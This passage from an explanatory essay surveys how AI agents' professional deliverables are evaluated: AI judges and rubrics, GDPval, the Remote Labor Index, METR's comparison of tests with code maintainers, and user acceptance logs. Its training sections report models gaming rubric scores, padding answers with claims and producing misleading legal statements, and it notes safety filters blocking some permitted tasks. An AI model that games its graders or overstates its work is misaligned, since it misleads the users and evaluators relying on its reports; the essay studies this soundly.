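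Judging from its F1 and error rate, Gandalf with Gemini 3 Flash finds roughly 87% of the unmet criteria. On a typical rubric it would miss about five unmet criteria and wrongly mark about five met ones as unmet. Checking a deliverable costs 41 cents, not much less than the roughly 60 cents that the agents' own work cost. *Agent-R²* (2026) reports that a judge that opens files with tools was too inefficient for training, and used a simpler judge that only looks at the files' contents.

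The ranking changes with the kind of work. Dücker and colleagues also tested the judges on 24 personal errands, such as arranging appointments and sending messages. Gandalf had the highest F1, 0.955, at a cost of $7.68, but AutoRubric reached 0.934 for $1.43. Archipelago fell to 0.842. The log records whether the agent sent a message, which a snapshot of the files may not show.

Gandalf's lead calls for some caution because its designers derived the nine kinds of check from an earlier version of the same banking rubrics and built Gandalf to handle them. The errands are a fairer test, but that dataset is not public. The designers expected written advice on banking conventions and access to the agent's own data tools to help, but neither made a measurable difference to F1. One likely reason is that so many criteria already contain the answer. Vaguer criteria would be harder for the judge to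 apply, and 24 tasks in one profession provide little evidence of how well it would do so.

### A hundred criteria, each slightly unreliable

A judge that is right on 90% of criteria will almost never mark a long rubric without a mistake. If its errors are independent, the chance of marking all 104 criteria correctly is

0.9¹⁰⁴ ≈ 0.000017,

or about one in 57,000. A perfect deliverable would have the same tiny chance of getting the full pass it deserves. At 99% accuracy the chance is 35%, and it takes 99.9% to reach 90%. Real errors are not independent, because a judge that opens the wrong sheet may get six criteria wrong at once. Bunched errors leave more rubrics without any mistake, but not enough to rescue a judge at 90%.

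Judge errors distort the average score much less. Suppose a deliverable meets 69 of 104 equally weighted criteria, for a true score of 66%. The judge passes about 62 of the 69 and wrongly passes 3 or 4 of the other 35, which gives 63%, with a typical random variation of 3 points either way. A better deliverable that meets 90 criteria has a true score of 87% and would get about 79%. It still scores higher, but the gap shrinks from 20 points to 16, a factor of 0.8, which is *J* from the first section (1 − 0.1 − 0.1).

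An AI judge can be good enough to rank or train models but far too unreliable to certify that a particular deliverable has no faults.

### High averages and full passes

Current agents are far from faultless at office work. *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes a benchmark of 91 tasks in four simulated projects that last several weeks. The agent must find what it needs in nearly 2,000 files, including exports with thousands of emails and chat messages, and some of them contradict each other. At the launch in June, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks. On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%, so judges' errors can't be the main reason for the 3% figure. The stronger models met about 55% of the criteria that depended on the instruction alone and about 40% of those that required five or more files.

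Later models are better, but it is hard to tell how much closer they are to a full pass because the headline number is an Elo rating, which measures how often one model's work beats another's. Artificial Analysis turns the rubric results into artificial matches and combines them with direct comparisons of analysis and presentation. *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, the current leaderboard, gives Claude Sonnet 5.5 1811 points, Claude Opus 5.5 1796 and Claude Fable 5.2 1781, on a scale that sets GPT-5.5 at medium effort to 1000. On an ordinary Elo scale, a model with a 15-point lead wins 52% of comparisons, and one with an 800-point lead wins nearly all of them. A model can win that often and still leave a criterion or two unmet every time.

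The gap between criteria met and tasks fully passed is clearer in legal work, where average scores are high. Harvey, a company that makes AI tools for lawyers, has a private set of 120 legal tasks that several organizations run. In Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026), Gemini 4 Argon meets 96.3% of the criteria but fully passes only 27.1% of the tasks. If every rubric had 57 criteria and the missed criteria were spread at random, 12% of tasks would pass. The actual rate is probably higher because the misses cluster in the harder tasks, though shorter rubrics would also raise it.

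The rubrics may explain part of the remaining gap. Vals AI reports that for the latest version, Harvey removed 17 criteria that no agent could have met. Each one made a whole task impossible to pass when every criterion had to be met, but barely lowered the average score. Vals AI had also found that the judges could not read tracked changes in Word files, so they could not properly mark criteria about contract edits until Vals AI fixed how they read the files.

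A lawyer may still prefer the stricter figure, which counts only tasks that meet every criterion. Mercor defends it, arguing that missing one material issue in a memo can change the economics of a deal. But this figure ignores the weights that the experts gave the criteria, so a badly named heading can fail a task just as an overlooked liability can. Artificial Analysis also counts the tasks that miss at most one or two criteria, which gives a better idea of how much correction the work needs.

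### Training on rubric scores

A long rubric suits training better than a single pass or fail because attempts that all fall short can still get different scores. In the most common method, a judge scores a group of attempts (often eight) at the same task, and training makes attempts that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Training on rubrics marked by an AI judge can work with quite little data. In *EnterpriseBench Corecraft*, Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) trained an agent on expert rubrics in a simulated customer support organization. After one pass through the training tasks, the share of new tasks it passed in full rose from 25.37% to 36.76%. It also improved by 4.5 to 7.4 percentage points on three outside benchmarks, which makes it less likely that the agent had merely learned to score well with one judge.

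With longer training, a model's rubric score can keep rising after its work stops improving. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) used a fixed rubric to train a small model, Qwen3-4B, to write short stories. The rubric score climbed almost to its maximum, but the stories' win rate against those of the untrained model stopped improving after a few hundred steps. They also trained models on one criterion at a time, such as plot coherence. The stories kept improving on that criterion, but their overall quality peaked at about step 100 and then declined.

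Their remedy changes the criteria before the model can exploit them. Training begins with one criterion and adds another every 100 steps. The newest criterion carries half the weight, and the older ones share the rest. The judge, an unchanging copy of the original model, now compares each of the eight stories with the other seven instead of scoring the stories, and a story's reward is the fraction of comparisons it wins. Three professional annotators, who made 500 comparisons each, preferred the trained model's stories to the original's 70.5% of the time.

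Motwani and colleagues tested the two changes separately, on stories and on answers to health questions. They report win rates against the untrained model on the FictionBench benchmark for stories, and improvements in HealthBench score for health answers.

| Training method | Stories | Health answers |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rubric, absolute scores | 57.5% | +8.26% |
| Fixed rubric, comparisons | 69.6% | not given |
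| Growing rubric, absolute scores | 55.7% | +13.40% |
| Growing rubric, comparisons | 73.9% | +14.60% |

Comparison accounts for most of the improvement in fiction, and the growing rubric accounts for most of it in health. Motwani and colleagues think this is because a question like whether a response lists all the side effects has a definite answer, so a judge can mark the response without comparing it to another. It is much easier to decide whether a plot is clear by comparing two stories. Both experiments used single pieces of text, and nobody has yet shown that the method works for an agent that spends hours producing files.

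### Poor work that satisfies the rubric

The main objection to rubrics is that work can meet the criteria and still be bad, as happened with the stalled stories. Mahmoud and colleagues distinguish two causes. The judge may credit something the work does not contain, or the rubric may leave out something that matters.

They studied both by training a small model on medical and science questions, and had a panel of three stronger models mark the same answers as a check. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the panel unanimously rejected 39% of the newly earned credits on medical questions at first, and 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. The most common mistake, a third of the total, was to give credit for a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part. The third criterion in the sales rubric is open to this mistake, since a lenient judge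 could pass a deck that names the right region but gives no cause, so the director should split it in two.

A stronger judge did not close the gaps in the rubrics. Judges preferred the trained model's answers when they had the rubric, but preferred the untrained model's when they didn't. The trained model's answers were more complete, but also less accurate, less concise and less relevant. Most of the gains came on criteria that an answer meets by including something, and a model can meet more of those by adding claims.

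For legal tasks, Artificial Analysis' *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* adds a check of every deliverable against its source documents. A task gets no credit if its deliverable contains a false statement that would mislead the reader about something substantive.

| Model | Criteria met | Misleading statements per task | Full passes after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra for Law 6.2 | 94.4% | 0.03 | 20.8% |
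| GPT-6.2 Astra | 93.8% | 0.06 | 15.0% |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 96.0% | 1.68 | 8.9% |

Muse Spark 1.3 is the best of the three when judged only on the rubric criteria, but a law firm that chose it on that basis would get more than one seriously misleading statement in a typical document.

The most natural reply to the objection is to write better criteria, and the added check is one example. Other methods try to do this automatically. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in a rubric before training starts, while *MetaRubric* (2026) rewards answers for supporting a claim as well as for including it, and revises criteria in response to the model's mistakes. An agent can also earn a high average by updating a record but never sending the notification the user needed, so *CompoWorld* (2026) gives extra weight to the criteria that few attempts meet. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides a random part of the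 rubric at every step so that the model cannot tailor its work to the whole list. When Motwani and colleagues tried dropping criteria at random, the win rate rose on one story benchmark and fell on another. All these methods help most with faults that a person or a model has already identified.

Another approach is to require evidence for every verdict. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a weekly report that states a completion rate of 92% when the source rows give 78%. A general AI judge may well pass the report. The paper's system instead writes a check that recalculates the rate and returns a receipt with the expected and observed values. The system tests each check on good, faulty and borderline examples before using it, and accepts a repair only if the repaired check still gets the earlier examples right. It then freezes the checks while the agent revises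 its work.

Feng and colleagues used these checks to improve and select finished work, not to train a model. The share of office tasks on which an agent succeeded three times out of three rose from 45% to 54%, but the average score rose by only 1.16 points out of 100, with a margin of error that includes no gain. Language models supplied the correct answers for the test examples, so a receipt shows how a check reached its verdict but does not prove that it checked the right thing.

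The third reply is to drop the lists and judge which of two results is better. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing lawyers score documents against rubrics and also compare them in pairs, for 30 legal tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote each document at three levels of quality, which the researchers controlled through its instructions. The lawyers gave 1,539 rubric scores and made 1,530 comparisons. On a rank correlation where 1 means the three versions were always put in the intended order, the comparisons reached 0.908 and the rubric scores 0.150. The comparisons also took less than half as long as the rubric scoring.

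That contrast makes a single comparison look more reliable than it is. One comparison favored the version intended to be better 66.9% of the time, against 54.2% for rubric scores, and the ranking is near-perfect only after many comparisons are combined. The researchers also set the intended order themselves, and these rubrics may have missed the differences they built in. Still, 54.2% is close to a coin toss, even though experienced lawyers did the scoring with criteria that other legal experts had written and reviewed. The problem was the rubrics, so a more accurate AI judge would not have fixed it.

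Pairwise comparison has two drawbacks. Eight attempts make 28 pairs to judge for every criterion, and the better of two documents may still be unfit to send to a client. Comparing every result with a professional's is one way to restore a fixed standard. The Remote Labor Index does this without a rubric, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

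## People judging finished work

In the Remote Labor Index and OpenAI's GDPval, as in automatically checked tasks, the agent gets one instruction, works alone and hands in its files. Then a person who knows the work judges the quality of the files. That person can notice that a chart covers a title or that a logo looks amateurish, even if nobody wrote a criterion for it. But they can't ask for another draft, so the agent still has to get everything right from the first request.

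### Blind comparisons in GDPval

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, collected 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations that people do mostly on a computer. They started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP and chose the computer-based occupations with the largest total wages in each. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience turned their own past work into tasks. Each task consists of a request, often with reference files, and the professional's deliverable. OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) gives a legal brief, an engineering blueprint and a nursing care plan as examples. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

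The published results come from 220 of these tasks. An expert in the same occupation reads the request and the reference files, then ranks two or more deliverables without being told who made them and writes down the reasons. One of the deliverables comes from the human professional. In this preference comparison, the expert judges which result is better without a fixed standard of correctness, although the professional's work serves as a reference point.

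Expert grading is also very expensive because it takes so much time. Each model made three deliverables for each of the 220 tasks, and three experts compared each deliverable with the professional's, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The average comparison took more than an hour, so testing a single model takes about a year of full-time work if an expert compares only one pair at a time. An AI judge that opens the files can grade a banking deliverable for 41 cents.

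The comparisons were not perfectly blind. OpenAI's models used many em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name. Experts who recognized these habits could have guessed which deliverable came from a model, and a dislike of AI writing would then have lowered the models' scores.

In September 2025 the best model was Claude Opus 4.1. Experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the professional's or better. It was especially strong on appearance, such as slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at calculations and following instructions. GPT-5 lost mostly because of formatting. Over half of its PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. Patwardhan and colleagues then added a general instruction to render the files as images and check them. The agent looked at its own deliverable in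 97% of runs, up from 15%. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and GPT-5's win rate rose by five percentage points. So the experts had marked GPT-5 down partly for errors it could have fixed by looking at its files.

Three months later the best published win rate was far higher. *GDPVAL* (Arora, 2025) discusses a win rate of 70.9% against professionals, around the release of GPT-5.2. Newer results judged by people are harder to find. OpenAI published no GDPval result for GPT-6 Astra, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Astra Scores 62.7% and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Many developers instead cite a version described in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. It uses the same occupations, but a panel of AI judges makes the comparisons, so its scores are not win rates judged by human experts.

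Even the human win rate doesn't show a manager how often an agent's work is good enough, because it only ranks that work against a professional's. Work that loses may still be usable, and work that wins may still be unfit to send if the professional's was poor. A narrow loss also counts the same as an empty file.

### Prompts that contain the whole job

The most common criticism of GDPval is about its prompts rather than its judging. Each prompt supplies context that an agent in an office would have to collect for itself, as the long request for a travel itinerary did. Patwardhan and colleagues agree that this is a limitation, and they found that models did worse when given less context. They also left out tasks that require communication between people, extensive tacit knowledge or proprietary software, so a win rate of 70.9% applies to unusually well-specified work.

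In *GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026), writing for the research firm SemiAnalysis, consider GDPval woefully inadequate for today's models because OpenAI designed it before capable agents existed. Their own benchmark, GDPx, came out in November 2026 and has 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, biology, law, finance and quantitative trading. They chose fields where they expect the most advanced models to earn the most money, and left out government, real estate and insurance. Fourteen specialized companies supplied the tasks.

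In its finance tasks, GDPx addresses the missing context by placing the agent in a simulated private equity deal, according to the business site Under30CEO. A fund is buying about 62% of a snack company for $880 million, and the agent has to find the relevant facts in roughly 2,000 files. The default time limit for a task is eight hours. At launch, nearly every model scored zero in finance and law.

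Claude Opus 5.5 had the best overall score at the launch, 12%, and GPT-6 Astra scored 9.6%, according to the benchmark's website, SemiAnalysis' *GDPx*. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 26, GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 19.3% and Claude Fable 5.2 16.4%. OpenAI's best score had doubled within a month of the benchmark's release.

The gap between 19.3% and 70.9% does not isolate the effect of missing context, because the two studies also chose their tasks differently. Patwardhan and colleagues tried to represent ordinary work in each occupation, while Kan and colleagues looked for tasks that the best models would usually fail. A low score on tasks selected for difficulty does not show what share of normal work an agent can do. GDPx also grades finance and law tasks as pass or fail by default, so a nearly complete deal analysis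 gets the same zero as a useless one. Safety filters lower some scores too, by stopping models from attempting certain tasks in biology, cybersecurity and alignment.

The task suppliers also have a commercial interest, because companies that sell training environments benefit when a prominent benchmark shows that models fail in their field. Cai objects to a similar routine in the market for training data. This interest doesn't make the tasks bad, and the domain experts who can write them often work at such companies. But GDPx is better evidence that agents struggle when they have to find the context themselves than of how often this happens in a typical job.

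### Would a reasonable client accept it?

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) address the question that GDPval leaves open. Their benchmark has 240 projects, most of them past jobs from the freelance platform Upwork, in fields such as architecture, video, game development, product design and music. Each project includes a brief, input files and the deliverable that a freelancer produced. The median project took the freelancer 11.5 hours and cost $200. A few took more than 100 hours or cost over $10,000.

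The agent receives the brief, the files and an instruction not to ask questions. When it finishes, an evaluator compares its work with the brief and the freelancer's deliverable, then chooses one of three ratings.

| Rating | Meaning | Counts as completed? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Worse than the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would not accept it | No |
| 2 | Satisfies the brief as well as the freelancer's work, and a reasonable client would accept it | Yes |
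| 3 | As for 2, and better overall than the freelancer's work | Yes |

Three evaluators rate each deliverable independently, and the majority decides. The agent's automation rate is the share of projects rated 2 or 3. The "reasonable client" standard is meant to keep personal taste out of the rating. An evaluator who dislikes minimalist logos should still pass one if the brief asked for a minimalist logo and a normal client would pay for it. The freelancer's work also sets the tolerance for mistakes. If it lacks a minor component, evaluators should not penalize the agent for leaving out the same one.

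Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed rubrics for each project but abandoned them because a deliverable could meet the criteria and still fall short of professional standards, particularly in design. For example, a logo brief might ask for a mountain, the company's name and two colors, and a clumsy drawing could include all of them. The researchers compare their method to how reviewers assess a paper or grant application, forming an overall view and explaining it in writing. But a second person can't check that verdict line by line, as they could with a completed rubric.

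Unlike GDPval's experts, these evaluators know which deliverable comes from the AI, and their training covers common AI mistakes, such as unreadable text in images. This helps them find real faults, but might also make them stricter with the agent than with a freelancer. They also work much faster than GDPval's experts, averaging 11.4 minutes per rating with a recommended maximum of 20, although the typical project is longer than a GDPval task.

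Quick evaluation was less of a problem because most failures were obvious. Among the AI deliverables, 17.6% had corrupted files and 35.7% were incomplete. One video lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Evaluators can reject such work quickly, but a nearly correct architectural model would take much longer to judge. Mazeika and colleagues expect evaluation times to grow as agents improve.

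To make the projects suitable for a standard test, they excluded several kinds of work:

- physical work, such as local photography;
- open-ended contracts with no finished project at the end;
- work that requires a team, such as project management;
- work that requires interaction with the client, such as tutoring;
- testing or using services that a client runs;
- collecting data from websites that forbid bots or have little traffic;
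- work whose success becomes clear only later, such as improving a site's search ranking;
- content writing, since AI could already do many such projects, and most legal work, for privacy reasons;
- deliverables that evaluators can't open in a web browser, such as desktop applications.

Excluding content writing makes the test harder than freelance work as a whole. Excluding jobs that require client interaction probably makes it easier, because the requests in those jobs change along the way. In the remaining projects, the freelancer and client may still have discussed the work before the client accepted it, in which case the agent's first attempt is compared with the freelancer's final version.

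In October 2025 the best agent was Manus, made by Butterfly Effect, which completed six of 240 projects, an automation rate of 2.5%. Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed five each. Manus's six projects were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2% of the total value, so it had mostly succeeded at cheaper jobs. The agents' successes included sound effects for a retro video game, advertisements, logos and interactive charts. The Center for AI Safety, which built the benchmark with Scale AI, has since reported a significant increase in automation, so the 2.5% rate is out of date.

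### How Elo ratings work

When all agents fail almost every project, the automation rate barely distinguishes them. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also had evaluators compare pairs of AI deliverables and say which was closer to being acceptable. They turned the answers into Elo ratings, a system that chess players use to predict who will win. If A and B have ratings *R*ₐ and *R*ᵦ, the predicted chance that A wins is

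P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᵦ − *R*ₐ)/400)).

Two sides with equal ratings each have a 50% chance of winning. With a 100-point lead, the higher-rated side has a 64% chance, and with a 400-point lead it has a 91% chance, or odds of ten to one.

AA-3D, a benchmark in which people compare interactive 3D scenes, provides a current example. In Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra has 1318 points and Claude Fable 5.2 has 1271. On the usual scale, the lead of 47 points gives

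1 / (1 + 10^(−47/400)) ≈ 0.57.

People would prefer Astra's scene to Fable's in 57 comparisons out of 100. That is a real lead, but a customer who tried both models on one scene could easily prefer Fable's.

AI benchmarks usually calculate all their ratings together, rather than updating them after every game as chess does. Mazeika and colleagues compared each pair of agents on at least ten projects and calculated how often each won, counting a draw as half a win. They then found the ratings that best predicted these results. Adding 500 points to every rating would leave the predictions unchanged, so one rating has to be fixed. The Remote Labor Index sets the human freelancers at 1000, while Artificial Analysis sets the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600 for its version of GDPval. A rating of 1300 on one leaderboard therefore can't be compared with a rating of 1300 on the other.

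Elo ratings are also less exact for large differences. In October 2025 Manus had 509 points, 491 fewer than the freelancers. The formula gives it a 5.6% chance of winning against them, yet evaluators found its work at least as good on only 2.5% of projects. The numbers differ because each agent's single rating has to fit its results against both people and other agents. The 2.5% is the better guide for deciding whether to hand over a project. The ratings are more useful for noticing progress before agents can complete many projects. Manus led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 98 points, enough to win almost two out of three comparisons, even though both failed nearly every project.

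### Agreement of 94% and of 71%

If human judgment is the standard, it matters whether two people reach the same verdict. The Remote Labor Index's evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, and GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time. These figures are not directly comparable as measures of reliability, because the two groups answered different questions and chance alone produces far more agreement on the Remote Labor Index's question.

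The 94.4% covers ratings of an agent's work against a freelancer's, where nearly every answer was a rejection. Imagine two evaluators who never open the files and each accept 3% of deliverables at random. They both reject with a probability of 0.97 × 0.97 and both accept with a probability of 0.03 × 0.03, so they agree

0.9409 + 0.0009 ≈ 94.2%

of the time. That is almost exactly the published figure. Cohen's kappa, which was 0.82 for the two bankers, corrects for chance agreement and would be about 0.04 here.

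The low kappa doesn't mean that the evaluators were guessing, because even careful evaluators have few chances to show that they agree on what is good when almost everything is bad. Kappa also depends heavily on how often a single evaluator accepted a deliverable, which Mazeika and colleagues did not publish. If that rate was 5% instead of 3%, chance agreement drops to 90.5% and kappa rises to 0.41.

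When evaluators compared two AI deliverables and could call a draw, they agreed only 56.9% of the time. This comparison is much more like GDPval's. The table shows these figures alongside the bankers' agreement on single criteria.

| What the two people judged | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index: acceptable or not, if each accepts 3% | 94.4% | 94.2% | 0.04 |
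| Remote Labor Index: acceptable or not, if each accepts 5% | 94.4% | 90.5% | 0.41 |
| Remote Labor Index: which of two AI deliverables is better | 56.9% | 33% | 0.36 |
| GDPval: which of two deliverables is better | 71% | 50% | 0.42 |
| Banking rubrics: does the work meet one criterion | 92% | 55% | 0.82 |

The 50% chance agreement for GDPval assumes two equally common answers. If draws were frequent, chance agreement would be lower and kappa higher. Even so, the two benchmarks look about equally reliable when the questions are similar. In the Remote Labor Index, one evaluator preferred the first deliverable and the other preferred the second in just 5.9% of cases. Most disagreements were between a preference and a draw.

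The bankers agreed much more, presumably because someone had already broken the work into narrow questions. This favors rubrics only if the criteria cover what matters. Lawyers' rubric scores barely put documents of different quality in the right order, so graders can agree closely on each line of a rubric and still judge the whole document poorly.

Mazeika and colleagues have better evidence for their results than the 94.4% figure. They checked every accepted deliverable themselves, which limits false acceptances. Two of them also reviewed a random comparison from each of 50 projects and found no false rejections. Finding none in a sample of 50 is still compatible with a false rejection rate of up to 5.8%, so the true rate for the best agent could have been around 8% instead of 2.5%. Even then, agents at the time would have failed the great majority of the projects.

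GDPval's disagreement also affects how to read its automatic grader, a model that OpenAI trained to imitate the experts' comparisons. It agreed with an expert 66% of the time, only five points less than another expert did. A simple model shows what this means. Suppose that each pair of deliverables has a better one, and that every expert independently picks it with probability *q*. Two experts then agree with probability

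*q*² + (1 − *q*)² = 0.71,

which gives *q* ≈ 0.82. For the grader to agree with such an expert 66% of the time, it must pick the better deliverable about 75% of the time. The majority of three experts would pick it 92% of the time.

Real comparisons vary in difficulty, so these numbers are rough. But they show why a grader nearly as consistent as one expert can be much worse than a small panel. Over 220 tasks, random mistakes partly cancel out, but a consistent preference for one model's style would not, and the agreement figure can't show whether the grader has one. Patwardhan and colleagues recommend human experts and offer the grader as a cheaper approximation.

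### Tests and reviewers judging the same code

The best way to find out how much an automatic check misses is to have a program and a person check the same work. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, did this for programming in 2025. Programming suits the comparison because open-source projects already use both checks. Automated tests run the new code, and the people responsible for the project, called maintainers, decide whether to merge it into the shared code.

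METR gave 18 tasks from two large open-source projects to an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The tasks had taken human developers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's work passed the original developers' tests, which the agent had not seen, 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points either way. METR staff then reviewed 15 of the contributions in detail and found none that a maintainer could merge without further work.

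Four of the 15 contributions passed every test. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting problems, and one did not correctly do what the task required. METR estimated that fixing these four would take a person 26 minutes each on average, about a third of the time a typical task took from scratch. So passing the tests indicated useful progress, but a person still had to finish the work. Four contributions are too few for precise rates, and the reviewers were not the projects' maintainers.

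In 2026 METR ran a larger study that dealt with both problems. Four active maintainers of three projects reviewed 296 AI contributions to 95 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a standard programming benchmark. The contributions came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human contributions that the projects had merged, without being told which contributions came from people. METR sent them only AI work that had passed the benchmark's tests and counted the rest as rejected.

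Maintainers accepted only 68% of the human contributions, even though all of them had previously been merged. Comparing test results directly with maintainers' decisions would therefore count rejections against the agents that human developers might also have received. METR adjusts by dividing the agents' acceptance rate by 0.68. Averaged over the five models, its published gaps imply the following rates.

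| | Agents | Human contributions |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the automatic tests | 57.6% | 100% |
| Accepted by maintainers | 22.7% | 68% |
| Accepted, after the adjustment | 22.7 / 0.68 = 33.4% | 100% |

The gap between tests and maintainers is 34.9 percentage points without the adjustment and 24.2 points (57.6 − 33.4) with it. According to METR, maintainers would reject roughly half of the contributions that pass the tests, even after allowing for the maintainers' strictness.

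The adjustment assumes that maintainers wrongly reject 32% of good work and never accept bad work. If they sometimes accept bad code, the true share of good AI work is lower than 33.4%. They may also have recognized some of the human contributions, which were already part of the projects. That would make 68% too high and the adjusted rate for agents too low. The 68% is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 contributions. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 55% to 81%, which gives a gap of roughly 16 to 30 points, so the tests passed too much work anywhere in that range.

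Maintainers rejected some contributions for being verbose or ignoring the project's conventions, and others for breaking unrelated code or failing to solve the problem. The second group matters most because a test suite is supposed to catch those failures. The tests seem to have rarely rejected acceptable work. Maintainers reviewed a small set of AI contributions that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found acceptable work on only one task.

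The choice of check can greatly change an estimate of what a model can do. METR often describes a model by the length of task, in human working time, that it completes half the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 on this benchmark, that length was about 50 minutes when tests judged the work and about 8 minutes when maintainers did. METR also found signs that the gap was growing, but this result depended on which models it included. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old, so the gaps may be larger or smaller for current agents.

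Outside programming, GDPval is a partial counterpart to METR's study, since its experts and its automatic grader also judged the same deliverables. METR found a gap of 24 points and can show that the tests were too lenient, because it knows what each check accepted. GDPval's 66% agreement doesn't show leniency, because its grader picks the better of two deliverables and could disagree with the experts a third of the time without favoring either the models or the professionals overall. The failed rubrics in the Remote Labor Index also seem too lenient, since some work met the criteria and still fell below professional standards, but Mazeika and colleagues don't report how often this happened.

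METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of producing acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and received no feedback, whereas a human developer usually revises a change after reviewers comment on it. Many of the faults, such as missing documentation, would have been easy to point out, and some of the rejected contributions might have needed little more than a one-line comment from a maintainer.

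## Acceptance during interactive use

In interactive use, writing that one-line comment and deciding to accept the result are both part of the job. Companies that run agents have records of millions of such decisions, which could be a readily available source of human verdicts on work that no program can score. But the records don't distinguish a user who accepted the result in a hurry from one who checked every figure.

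### What a session leaves in the log

The sales manager from the first section sent off the fourth draft of a deck. A log of that session might look like this.

| Step | What the manager does | What the log contains | What is missing from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | Asks for the Q3 deck | One message | Who will see the deck |
| Correction | Asks for a slide on the north | A follow-up message | Whether the draft was poor or gave the manager an idea |
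| Changed goal | Has the agent cut half the slides | Another follow-up | The board has replaced the sales team as the audience |
| Partial edit | Types the right total over a wrong one | One changed number | Somebody booked a contract in the wrong month |
| Acceptance | Downloads the file and sends it | A download | Whether the manager checked the other figures |

The second draft may have been fine for the sales team until the manager remembered the board, which needed something shorter. A developer who counted every follow-up as a failure would still conclude that the first three drafts were all bad.

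Acceptance shows that the manager would rather use the deck than spend more time on it, which can be true even of a poor deck when the board meeting is half an hour away.

Edits are more informative, because the log then holds both the agent's version and the one the manager wanted. But the size of an edit shows little about its importance. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from clinicians to patients, and a common measure in them is edit distance, which counts the changes between two texts. By that measure, adding a zero to a dose is a smaller edit than changing ten words to make a greeting warmer.

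A user who asks for a retry may be complaining about the draft or adding a new request. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected negative feedback from real chatbot conversations. One user asked for a pasta recipe and later said that it should be vegan, which doesn't make the first recipe bad. A language model judged that only 47.9% of the feedback applied to everyone who might ask the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample of these judgments and agreed with 86.1% of them.

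A user who interrupts an agent may be frustrated or may already have what they need. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sorted 500,000 interruptions of its programming agent, Claude Code, by apparent reason. In 7% of them, the user had received enough help to continue alone, and in another 7% the user wanted to take the next step themselves. In 17%, the user interrupted because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

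Acceptance is hardest to judge when the user doesn't respond. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) describes a New York health system where software drafted a reply to every patient message, including the 80% that nobody answered. Many of those messages may have needed no answer, so counting their drafts as rejections would make the software look far worse than it was. Changes in use under similar conditions are more informative. The share of drafts used by the 75 professionals in the study rose from 12% to 20% after the hospital refined the prompts.

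### Approving an action and accepting a result

Many agents ask for permission before they act. By default, Claude Code asks before every action. Granting permission lets the agent act, but the user still has to decide whether the result is good enough to accept. The manager could let the agent open every file on the shared drive and still reject all four decks, or accept the fourth deck but refuse to let the agent email it to the board. Users usually grant permission before there is any result to judge, so a high approval rate for these requests is not evidence of good work.

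Anthropic's data, published in February 2026, is mostly about permission. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code take every action without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. (A turn is one stretch of work by the agent, typically about 45 seconds.) Anthropic's explanation is that beginners approve each step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but people who disliked the agent probably left long before their 750th session, so the figures reflect both what users learned and which users stayed.

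Claude Code's users are overwhelmingly programmers, who can often undo a bad change and rerun the tests. Anthropic also looked at agents that other companies build on its models, where software engineering made up nearly half of the actions. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. If office agents follow the same pattern, users will approve fewer steps as deliverables get larger and will have to catch more mistakes in the final review.

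Only 5% of the interruptions in Claude Code were to change the requirements. Goals may change more often than this suggests, because people like the sales manager usually change theirs after reading a draft, when there is nothing to interrupt.

### How good a draft has to be to save time

Reviewing an agent's work takes time, and so does replacing it when it isn't good enough. If the user gives the agent one attempt and does the task by hand when the draft fails, the expected time is

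prompting + review + (1 − *p*) × time by hand,

where *p* is the chance that the draft is good enough. Take a task that needs 60 minutes by hand, 5 minutes of prompting and 10 of review. The agent saves time if

5 + 10 + 60 × (1 − *p*) < 60, which means *p* > 15/60 = 25%.

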